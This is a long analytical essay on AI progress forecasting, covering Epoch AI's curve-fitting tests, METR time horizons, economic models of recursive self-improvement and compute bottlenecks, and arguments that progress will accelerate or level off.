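In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether progress had been steady, had changed pace once, or was speeding up continuously. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index built from several maths benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems. Progress on a measure counts as steady if it follows a straight line. Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure, where y is the score and t is the time in years.

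| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Constant within each group |
| Line with an optional break | One line, or two that meet at a break | Changes once at most |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
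| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Keeps rising |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same factor each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

A flexible curve can always closely match the points it was fitted to, so Epoch tested the curves on later points. It fitted each curve to the early part of the data, measured its error in predicting later models, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The first fit used data up to January 2024 for METR's horizon, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for maths and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch calculated errors for forecasts of several lengths and had decided beforehand to use six months as its main test.

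The choice of models could have biased the result, so Epoch prepared the data in four ways. It used only record-setting models, only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the best score available on each day, and a smoothed version of those daily scores. Smoothing corrects for more frequent releases, which can look like faster progress. The broad conclusions held in all four versions.

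The ECI, METR's time horizon and the maths index all showed strong evidence of acceleration, compared with a single straight-line trend from 2023 onward. Across the three, fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, started with a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

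On WeirdML, a single straight line fit best. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers haven't used reinforcement learning to train models for such conditions. But only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change in the trend.

Epoch also tested how robust each top ranking was by dropping single observations or blocks of a tenth of the data and ranking the curves again. For each of the three accelerating measures, several other curves that bend upwards did nearly as well as the split, so Epoch couldn't settle on a precise growth rate.

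Six months is too short to tell a straight line from a slight upward curve. Suppose the ECI is rising at 15 points a year, and that rate either stays constant or increases steadily by 3 points each year. After six months, the scores in the two cases would differ by less than 0.4 points, which no benchmark could detect. After three years, they would differ by 13.5 points, or nearly three doublings of the time horizon.

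The cause of the break is also less certain than the name "reasoning split" suggests. Epoch points out that within the same few months, developers began doing more reinforcement learning, letting models use more compute on each answer, and having them write out their reasoning. Epoch's other analysis also puts the ECI's change of pace in April 2024, months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model that autumn. The date may be early because a fitted line that can bend but not jump has to turn upwards before a jump to reach the scores that follow it.

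Two straight lines support the steady view only if breaks between them are rare. If developers find a new method every couple of years and each one makes the line steeper, the whole series grows faster than exponentially, even though each segment is exponential. Robin Hanson's history of the world economy follows this pattern. The single break between the two lines is not enough to estimate how often breaks occur.

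### Should a forecast assume further acceleration?

Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, thinks it unreasonable to put more than about 5% weight on a faster-than-exponential fit to METR's time horizons or similar recent measurements. He makes an exception for acceleration caused by AI speeding up AI research.

The data look too thin for such a fit. METR's January trend on the new tasks rests on 11 record-setting models, many with horizons uncertain by a factor of two. That is enough to estimate a rough slope, but fitting a curve that bends also requires estimating how quickly the slope is changing, and small errors in that estimate lead to very large errors in forecasts several years ahead.

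Forecasters who use a bending curve have largely agreed with Hilton about the data, but they have conceptual reasons for using it. One is that long projects depend on general skills such as planning and correcting mistakes, so an AI that has learned to handle a task of several weeks should need little more to handle one of several months. Hilton doubts this. One reason for doubt, given by a commenter on Todd's essay, is that being able to complete a feature in a few weeks doesn't make a junior programmer as good as a senior one at guiding a huge project over years. METR accepts that there is a good argument for faster-than-exponential growth eventually, because an AI that could do everything people do might have no limit on its time horizon. But it has little data on how strong the effect would be.

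Newer data from the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, bear on the part of the question that Hilton set aside. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, gained about six months' worth of progress on the AECI in two months. Todd thought this jump was most likely a fluke, or the result of an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't repeat. If so, later models should have returned to the old rate of progress from a higher starting point.

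METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on models that Anthropic had not released. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with the same slope afterwards, but that the unreleased models rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fit the points well, which is still a considerable acceleration but less than METR's estimate.

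Epoch's ECI rose by about 8 points a year before 2024 and about 15 after, and dprkay reads METR's recent AECI trend as 29 points a year, so the rate appears to have nearly doubled each time. But the 29 comes from one company's index, which probably contains more coding and agentic tasks (work that a model carries out over many steps) and includes models the public can't use. Todd also notes that Anthropic had been behind on the ECI, so some of its fast progress may have been catching up. The ECI, which tracks the best score from any company, was still rising at 14 points a year in September.

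Hilton's advice about curve-fitting still holds, since a change of slope at one company doesn't show how the slope will change next. But his exception now matters more than the advice, because METR attributes most of the acceleration at Anthropic to the use of AI in research. According to Infobae, METR also warns that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low. If so, part of the apparent speed-up is a return to a more normal rate.

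## The view that progress is faster than exponential

Curves that keep bending upwards fit the recent data nearly as well as two straight lines do, so the data alone don't show that acceleration will continue. The main reason given for expecting it to continue is the research feedback loop.

A machine that can design better machines need not cause an intelligence explosion, although Good wrote in 1965 that it "unquestionably" would. Suppose such a machine designs one 10% better than itself, which designs one 5% better, and so on, with the gain halving each time. Every machine improves on the last, but none is more than about 21% better than the original. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that AI could take over all of AI research without an explosion if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough, or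 if research runs short of something that AI can't supply.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* put the question as an equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. People supply the effort at first, but once the system does most of the work on itself, optimisation power rises with the system's intelligence. If optimisation power rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance falls, growth is faster than exponential. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, it cancels the increase in optimisation power and growth is linear.

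So the answer depends on how recalcitrance changes, which the equation does not specify. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* likewise treats the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much ability a mind gains by using its existing ability to improve itself.

### The condition for acceleration

Economists have an equation whose terms they can try to estimate. Charles Jones published it in 1995 to describe technology in general, and several groups now apply it to AI. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A halves the compute needed for the same result, and let R be research effort. Then

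growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

where δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling research effort speeds up progress by only 52%. The exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 29% unless research effort rises to compensate. According to Cunningham and colleagues, industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort just to keep growth steady.

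With a fixed number of human researchers, A's percentage growth rate therefore keeps falling. It stays constant only if research effort R grows exponentially, with λ times the growth rate of R equal to β times the growth rate of A.

Now suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A. Putting A in place of R gives

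growth rate of A ∝ A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and growth is hyperbolic. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, growth slows even though AI does all the work. The table shows how long successive doublings of A take if λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes a year.

| λ/β | β | Time for the first ten doublings | Length of the eleventh doubling |
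|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 16.7 years | 34 months |
| 1 | 0.6 | 10 years | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 7.5 years | 6 months |
| 2 | 0.3 | 4.7 years | 1.5 months |

In the last two rows, the formula reaches infinity after about 15 years and 5 years. But a ratio slightly above 1 makes only a modest difference for a long time. At 1.2, a thousandfold gain takes seven and a half years, compared with ten at a ratio of 1. Automating the research might also make the first doubling much shorter, which would shorten every other time in the table.

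In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out that this model describes explosive growth in the amount of AI labour, so it is not really a model of an intelligence explosion. The variable A measures how efficiently AI researchers run, and they may be no smarter than before. Ord treats the model as something of a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter.

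### Acceleration in economic history

A similar loop may already have driven human population growth, with better technology feeding more people and more people having more ideas. Ord describes a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer, which found that over the last million years the growth rate of the human population had been roughly proportional to its size, making growth hyperbolic.

Hanson instead describes the history of the world economy as three exponential segments with jumps in the growth rate between them. Like a smooth hyperbola, this pattern implies enormous acceleration overall, but it leads to a different forecast. A hyperbola reaches infinity at a specific date, while Hanson's pattern suggests that another jump may come, though three segments are far too few to predict when.

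Estimates of population and output for nearly all of this period are later reconstructions, and some rest on very little evidence. This matters a great deal for choosing between Kremer's curve and Hanson's steps, but much less for whether growth accelerated at all. Hanson's longest and shortest doubling times differ by a factor of about 35,000, so the early figures could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing the conclusion that it did.

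A worse problem is that the hyperbola stopped fitting the data. The world population's growth rate has been falling since the 1960s, as people in richer countries chose to have fewer children. As a result, more technology no longer produced proportionally more researchers.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments on both sides, describes how AI might restore the increasing returns that once made growth faster than exponential. A company that wants more AI workers can use its revenue to buy more chips, without waiting for people to grow up. I think this is a good argument that the old pattern could return, but it depends on AI being able to replace human labour widely, which historical data can't show.

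### Estimates of λ/β

Nobody can observe λ or β directly. But when growth is steady, the two sides of the balance described above are equal, so λ/β is the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R.

Cunningham and colleagues used this to make a rough estimate. Software efficiency had been tripling every year. They assumed that research effort had too, because staff numbers at leading AI companies had been growing two- to threefold a year and the stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these two growth factors is 1, which is the borderline between progress slowing down and speeding up.

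If research effort tripled every year, the 2024 estimate of efficiency gains would imply a λ/β between 0.5 and 1.5, a range that includes both sides of that borderline. That estimate covers only pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Anson Ho of Epoch AI later estimated a tenfold gain per year from all software improvements combined, which would make λ/β 2.1. Cunningham and colleagues list Ho's estimate but don't use it in their calculation.

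Errors in R could also move the ratio the other way. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort has grown much faster than staff numbers suggest, each unit of effort has produced less progress.

Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, is similarly undecided. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate* gives a probability of about 50% that the software loop alone could sustain accelerating progress.

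Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, estimate a chance of about 60% that full automation of AI research would compress more than three years of progress into one. This is compatible with the 50% because switching from human to AI researchers would bring a one-time speed-up, which could produce three years of progress quickly even if λ/β were below 1 and progress then slowed.

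These estimates don't independently confirm each other. Davidson and Houlden explain that their paper and an earlier one by Daniel Eth and Davidson both draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates by Tamay Besiroglu and others.

### Experiments need chips

The derivation assumed that research effort grows in step with AI labour. Critics reply that researchers also need compute to run experiments, and that a million AI researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips would spend most of their time waiting to use them. This is plausible given how much compute experiments already use. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

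The equation shows how much this could matter. Suppose research effort combines labour and experiments as follows:

R = labour^(1/3) × experiments^(2/3)

The one-third is loosely based on an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training leading models. If AI labour grows in proportion to A while the number of experiments stays fixed, R grows only as A^(1/3). Acceleration then requires λ/3 to exceed β, so λ/β must be above 3, which is higher than any of the figures above. Even this formula favours acceleration, because it assumes that extra labour can always make up for some missing experiments. If every project needs a fixed amount of both, adding labour alone soon stops increasing R.

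But more efficient software also reduces the compute that experiments need. If doubling A halves the compute per experiment, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, so R is again proportional to A and the original condition applies. Much therefore depends on whether small experiments can replace large ones.

There is some evidence that they can't do so entirely. Hans Gundlach and others estimated in 2025 that progress in pretraining algorithms had been worth 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. In other words, many of the improvements pay off only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case in which capability is

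C = min(A, T) × T

where T is training compute. Better algorithms help until A equals T. After that, capability is stuck at T² until somebody builds more chips, however many AI researchers are at work.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to determine how well labour can substitute for experimental compute by studying how research inputs responded to changes in relative prices. Cunningham and colleagues, a team that includes Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive. An AI company could test this by giving randomly chosen teams more staff or more compute, but that would be expensive.

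A different reply is that the supply of chips won't stay fixed. AI could also design better chips, and the money it earns could pay for more factories. Forethought estimates about a 65% chance that improving chip technology alone would sustain acceleration, and about an 80% chance that expanding chip production alone would. The chance is presumably highest for production because building another factory of the same design doesn't require new ideas, so β doesn't apply.

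Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) modelled these loops together in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth*. They found that growth becomes explosive if the loops are jointly strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if no single loop is. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of the work in other sectors led within six years to a singularity, the point at which the formula reaches infinity. Shortages of other inputs didn't change that result as long as automation advanced fast enough.

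I think this answers the claim that limited compute must stop the loop. But an acceleration that has to wait for factories and power plants would be much less sudden, because they take years to build, while software can improve overnight.

Research may also depend on skills that AI lacks. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) starts from the common observation that AI agents have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit. This would limit how far AI could speed up its own development. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process eventually needed no compute at all, overall efficiency would only double. Progress would look very fast for a while, then stop until AI or people began improving the other process.

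### Each round takes time

Some research steps can't be shortened by adding researchers. If a training run takes three months, a thousand AI researchers will wait as long for the result as ten would. The equation omits this delay because it models A as feeding back on itself continuously.

Ord worked out what changes when feedback comes in rounds, whose length he calls the generation time. In an example he takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI systems doing research double the speed of computers in two years. They then run on the faster computers, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on, with infinitely many doublings fitting into four years.

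If no round can take less than three months, the rounds last 24, 12, 6 and then 3 months each. Growth is faster than exponential for the first few rounds, then exponential, with a doubling time one-eighth as long as at the start. Ord proves that the curve can't reach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Bigger gains in each round don't remove that requirement, although they can still make growth faster than any exponential.

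Generation times vary a lot. According to Ord, finding a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades, and designing a better pretraining run takes months. Rewriting the scaffolding, the ordinary software through which a model uses its tools, might take seconds. But improving the scaffolding would soon stop helping if the model stayed the same. AI could shorten the slower loops considerably, for example by making training faster, but probably not without limit.

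Ord therefore finds it plausible that progress would shift from an exponential at human speed to a much steeper one at machine speed, growing faster than exponentially during the transition, and finally level off. Anyone measuring during the transition could easily mistake it for hyperbolic growth. For example, if monthly growth rates were 10%, then 20%, then 30%, the total would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), which, unlike hyperbolic growth, is finite at every point in time. He adds that no measurement over a limited period can show whether a curve is heading for infinity, because that depends on how the curve behaves at all higher levels.

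In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord said that self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, though he still finds one credible. The mathematics doesn't reassure him much, because if AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, the world would still get a decade of progress every year.

### Infinite time horizons

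METR accepts an argument for eventual faster-than-exponential growth, and this argument doesn't involve AI research. An exponential is finite at every date, so if a system with an infinite time horizon will ever exist, the horizon must eventually grow faster than any exponential.

The logic is sound, but the conclusion may reflect the measure more than AI itself. If a model makes fatal mistakes at a constant rate of r per hour of human work, its 50% time horizon is 0.69/r hours. The table shows what happens if r falls by the same amount each year.

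| Year | Fatal mistakes per hour | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.4 hours |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.7 hours |
| 2 | 0.3 | 2.3 hours |
| 3 | 0.2 | 3.5 hours |
| 4 | 0.1 | 6.9 hours |
| 5 | 0 | Infinite |

The mistakes decline linearly, which makes the horizon grow hyperbolically. The only change in year 5 is that the model stops making fatal mistakes on this kind of task. If r halved every year, it would never reach zero, and the horizon would keep growing exponentially.

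Ord makes the same point about the time horizon. The horizon can become infinite while the percentage of tasks a model completes only reaches its maximum of 100%. Most other changes of scale, such as taking a logarithm, would leave the infinity in place. A system with an infinite horizon might still be unable to learn on the job or have original ideas, if the tasks don't test for these. It also wouldn't necessarily do research any faster, since the horizon measures the length of tasks, not the speed of work.

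This argument is a good reason not to extrapolate METR's straight line indefinitely, but forecasters who use it have to make their own assumptions about when the line starts to bend and how sharply.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure how strong the feedback is today, when AI does only some of the research. They ask whether AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing, which they call "self-sustaining acceleration".

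The loop has three links. More research effort makes software more efficient, more efficient software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues express the strength of each link as an elasticity, the percentage change in its output caused by a 1% change in its input. The acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three elasticities is more than 1.

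The link from effort to efficiency is λ/β, which they set at 1. They estimated the link from efficiency to capability from Epoch AI's data on how the ECI rises with training compute, assuming that better algorithms and more compute have the same effect. By their figures, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. With λ/β at 1, the loop just sustains itself if those 4.5 points also double research effort, which is roughly 15% more effort for each ECI point.

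The remaining link is the hardest to measure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when AI's effect on programmers' productivity was not clearly above zero. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a survey Anthropic published in April 2026, its staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

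Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. Total research output also rises by a smaller factor than staff speed, because research needs more than staff time. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

That conclusion is sensitive to λ/β. If software efficiency has been growing tenfold a year, λ/β is 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7% per point, which the reported 9% would exceed. The lower self-reports from METR's survey of technical workers, a gain of 1.4 to 2 times, amount to at most about 4% per point, which would still be below the threshold.

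The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the effect of each additional point has probably been rising. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. If AI went from doubling research effort to quadrupling it within the last four or five points, the loop would already have reached the threshold over that stretch, but this would not show in the average.

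In a note for METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who helped write the paper, described the calculation as a very loose first draft. They listed many reasons why an acceleration might fade, including shortages of data and compute, but did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They could not rule out a rapid, lasting acceleration.

Progress can still speed up if the feedback loop falls short of the threshold. The test holds staff and compute fixed, but both have been roughly tripling every year, and AI's contribution is growing too. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has sped up is therefore compatible with a loop that would slow down if staff and compute stopped growing.

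## The view that progress will slow

AI companies can't triple their staff and computing power every year forever, so progress that depends on those increases must eventually slow. People disagree about whether that will happen soon and about what will slow. Some expect AI capabilities to level off. Others think large language models (LLMs) have a limit that a different method could exceed, or that AI will keep improving while the rest of the economy takes decades to make use of it. Someone can hold any one of these views and reject the others.

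### Why early data can't show a ceiling

Let L be a logistic curve with ceiling K, and let E be the exponential that L resembled at the start. The logistic formula then becomes

L = K × E / (K + E)

If p is the fraction of the ceiling that the curve has reached, so that p = L/K, this simplifies to

L = E × (1 − p)

At a tenth of its ceiling, a logistic curve is only 10% below the exponential it initially follows, or about 18 days behind if the doubling time is four months. At half the ceiling, it is 50% below, or one full doubling time behind. Its proportional growth rate also falls by the fraction of the ceiling reached, so at half the ceiling it is half what it was at the start.

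No current measurement of AI can detect a 10% shortfall from an exponential trend. METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 is uncertain by far more than that. If time horizons were levelling off toward a ceiling of 120 hours, 12 hours would be 10% below the 13.3 hours that a pure exponential would have reached. Going from a tenth of the ceiling to half of it would then take only about 3.2 doubling times, or 13 months in this example. A trend that looks exponential today could therefore be growing at half the rate a year from now.

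A straight line rules out a nearby ceiling, because a curve at 90% of its ceiling would already be more than three doublings behind the exponential trend. Each further doubling without a bend in the line raises the lowest ceiling that could fit the data.

*Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, reports that some specialists trust no estimate of an S-curve's ceiling made before the curve's midpoint. It also warns that fitting programs tend to flatten the curve as early and as low as possible, and recommends favouring the fit with the highest ceiling. COVID-19 cases in America rose in two S-shaped steps between March and July 2020, so a ceiling fitted to the first step would have been too low.

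### A bend dated to June 2025

METR rejected a logistic curve for its time horizons. However, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted one to 15 record-setting models released up to November 2025 and put its midpoint at 6 June 2025, already in the past.

The best models had horizons of about two hours at that date. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, so the fit implied a ceiling of roughly four hours. Claude Opus 4.6, which has a 12-hour horizon, came out in the same month as the paper. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* puts this forecast first in a list of premature predictions of levelling off, ahead of official forecasts that, year after year, expected solar power to stop accelerating.

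The way Ge and colleagues fitted the curve helps explain the miss. METR minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so a 20% error counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, so a 20% error on a two-hour horizon counts 36 times as much as missing GPT-4's four-minute horizon entirely. The last few models therefore largely determined the curve, and a short stretch of an exponential looks much like the nearly straight middle of an S-curve.

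The same paper contains a second model, in which the horizon is the product of a "base" ability and a boost from reasoning, each following its own S-curve. The base curve had its midpoint in November 2024 and the reasoning curve in June 2026. This model stayed close to METR's original trend until July 2026 and then levelled off. At METR's seven-month doubling time, the horizon would have grown from GPT-5's 2.3 hours to about seven hours by July, but Opus 4.6 had already passed seven hours in February, so the second forecast was also too low. Growth could still have slowed from a higher level, but the ECI was rising at its usual 14 points a year in September.

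Ge and colleagues described their curves as a plausible alternative to METR's, not a refutation, because the data alone could not rule out either. Their forecasts failed, but this more modest claim still holds.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a later reanalysis, found a reason why one might have expected horizon growth to slow after 2024. It used the results of 26 AI models to estimate how hard each of METR's 228 tasks is for AI. Difficulty barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30, but outside that range it rises steadily with the logarithm of task length. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

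Leading models crossed the easy stretch between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. If their underlying ability had been rising at a constant rate, their horizons should have grown more slowly after that, but the longest horizon rose from about one hour to 12 hours over the next year. Nguyen and Fithian, whose data run to May 2026, don't dispute that the growth is exponential.

### Steady gains from growing inputs

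A better argument for a slowdown looks at what the growth has cost. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, divided the growth of a technology into two parts:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

In "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), Bloom et al. found that Moore's law held for decades only because the number of researchers kept rising. Doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Research productivity, meaning each researcher's contribution to the growth rate, had therefore fallen by about 6.8% a year. For crop yields, it fell by about 5% a year. In the American economy as a whole, research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity had fallen 41-fold.

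Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that this treats exponential growth as normal. Chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so the latest doubling added 32 million times as much density as the first. Measured by the density added, needing 18 times as many researchers is hardly a decline. The objection is fair as a point about the word "harder", but it doesn't support the expectation that exponential growth will continue, because keeping the percentage growth rate constant still took ever more people.

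The equation for AI research in the previous section shows what would happen if those people stopped arriving. Suppose research effort and software efficiency have both been tripling every year, and effort then freezes. Efficiency growth would slow from 3-fold a year to 1.7-fold a year within 11 months if λ is 1, or within 18 months if λ is 0.6. For chips, where research effort grew far more slowly, an equivalent slowdown would take about 15 years. AI's fast progress has relied on fast-growing inputs, so a freeze would slow it sooner, unless AI itself supplied the missing effort.

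Capital spending is still growing. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on capital in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. They expect to spend $720 to $740 billion for the whole year. By his figures they spent about $250 billion in 2024, so their spending has grown by a factor of about 1.7 a year. At that rate it would reach $6 trillion in 2030, around a fifth of current American GDP.

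Google, Meta and Amazon can no longer pay for the increases out of their own income, though Microsoft still can. The three had $36.4 billion left over after capital spending in the third quarter of 2025 but were $45.2 billion short a year later, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times. Microsoft still had $18.6 billion left over. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that these four companies and Oracle sold $218 billion of bonds in nine months.

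Investors have begun to object. Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion in market value in a day, even though sales at its cloud division had more than doubled, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026). But LaC News24 also cites a Bank of America estimate that capital spending could reach $1.16 trillion in 2027. That would be growth of at most about 60%, slightly less than before.

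Supply is a constraint as well as money. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because suppliers were late in delivering data-centre capacity. New power plants and memory factories also take years to build, and if they fall behind, extra spending mostly raises prices. Todd had already found a sharp rise in the price of compute in early 2026.

If spending stopped growing, progress would slow but not stop at once. If the price of compute went back to falling by 30% a year, a fixed budget would buy about 1.4 times as much compute each year. Combined with efficiency gains of 2.8 times a year, effective compute would grow fourfold a year instead of tenfold. The formula that links effective compute to METR's long-run trend implies that the time horizon would then double about every 11 months instead of every six and a half. The slowdown would be greater if better algorithms also depend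 on more compute for experiments.

### The cost of reasoning models

After 2024, reinforcement learning let AI developers improve their models with little additional compute. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Ord calculated how soon it would stop being possible to do this with so little compute. The table shows the calculation, with pretraining compute set to 1.

| Reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
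|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

Each row has ten times as much reinforcement learning as the one above. The early steps add almost nothing to the total cost of training, but the later ones multiply it. Ord thought xAI's Grok 4 had reached the third row by July 2025 and that other companies were close to it.

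Ord also argued that reinforcement learning makes poor use of compute. In OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model, the score on a mathematics competition rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much compute for answering, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much for reinforcement learning. At that slower rate, going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. By his rough estimate, matching the jump from one GPT generation to the next would take a million times as much, which for a model like Grok 4 would use five years of the world's electricity. He expected one or two more jumps beyond GPT-5 before this route became too expensive.

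Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord estimated these slopes from a few points on charts with missing labels. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In one much smaller-scale comparison, a newer reinforcement learning method gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute as an older one. OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient when it was such a small part of the budget, so the company's first results may understate what is possible.

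If training gets too expensive, developers can still let models think for longer, but that adds a compute cost to every task. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord divided what an AI costs to do a task by the hours the task takes a person. OpenAI's o3 cost $40 an hour on the tasks where it was cheapest but $350 an hour at its full 1.5-hour horizon, compared with $120 for a human engineer. GPT-5 cost $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. Across the models he looked at, longer horizons tended to come with higher hourly costs. The sample was small, though, and Ord suspected that the prices for OpenAI's models were several times too high.

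Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that longer tasks use more compute just as they take people more time, so this alone doesn't make AI expensive compared with people. Ord's figures already allow for this by dividing cost by human hours. The disagreement is therefore over whether the hourly cost at the frontier has been rising, and Redwood Research suspects that it wasn't for most of the progress in 2025.

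The cost of using a new ability soon falls. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability drops very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year, although benchmarks may overstate the ability of the small models that make this possible. At that rate, o3's cost would fall from $350 an hour to the engineer's $120 in six to eight months. High running costs would then delay the use of each new ability by months, unless each new ability started at a higher price than the last.

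It is too early to judge Ord's forecast. In *the scaling series discussion thread with toby ord*, he expected a bit of a slowdown in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". The ECI shows no slowdown so far. He also warned that METR's time horizons might keep rising in 2026 as developers spent more on each answer, since METR doesn't count the cost. A fair test would have to track what models can do both at a fixed price and with no limit on spending.

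### Ceilings and new methods

Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that LLMs can't lead to human-level intelligence. One of his arguments concerns errors that build up. If a model has a chance e of going fatally wrong at each step, its chance of getting through n steps is

(1 − e)^n

With an error rate of 1%, the model survives 100 steps 37% of the time and 1,000 steps almost never.

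The formula is right, but the error rate e can fall, and cutting it tenfold lets a model complete about ten times as many steps before failing. Ge and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Sinha and others, which showed that small gains in accuracy per step can compound into exponential growth in the length of tasks a model can complete. A model that detects its mistakes can also correct them, so fewer of them cause the task to fail.

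LeCun's deeper objection is that text teaches a model too little about how the physical world behaves. He expects systems that learn from video and other sensory data to do better. If he is right, the limit applies to LLMs rather than to AI in general, and progress would level off only until a better method took over. He doesn't say when LLMs will reach that limit, so steady progress on benchmarks can't refute his claim outright.

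More specific claims of a ceiling have done badly. François Chollet published the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in 2019 to test whether a program could handle unfamiliar problems, and for years LLMs solved very few of them. By 2026 the organisation that runs the test had verified scores of 98%.

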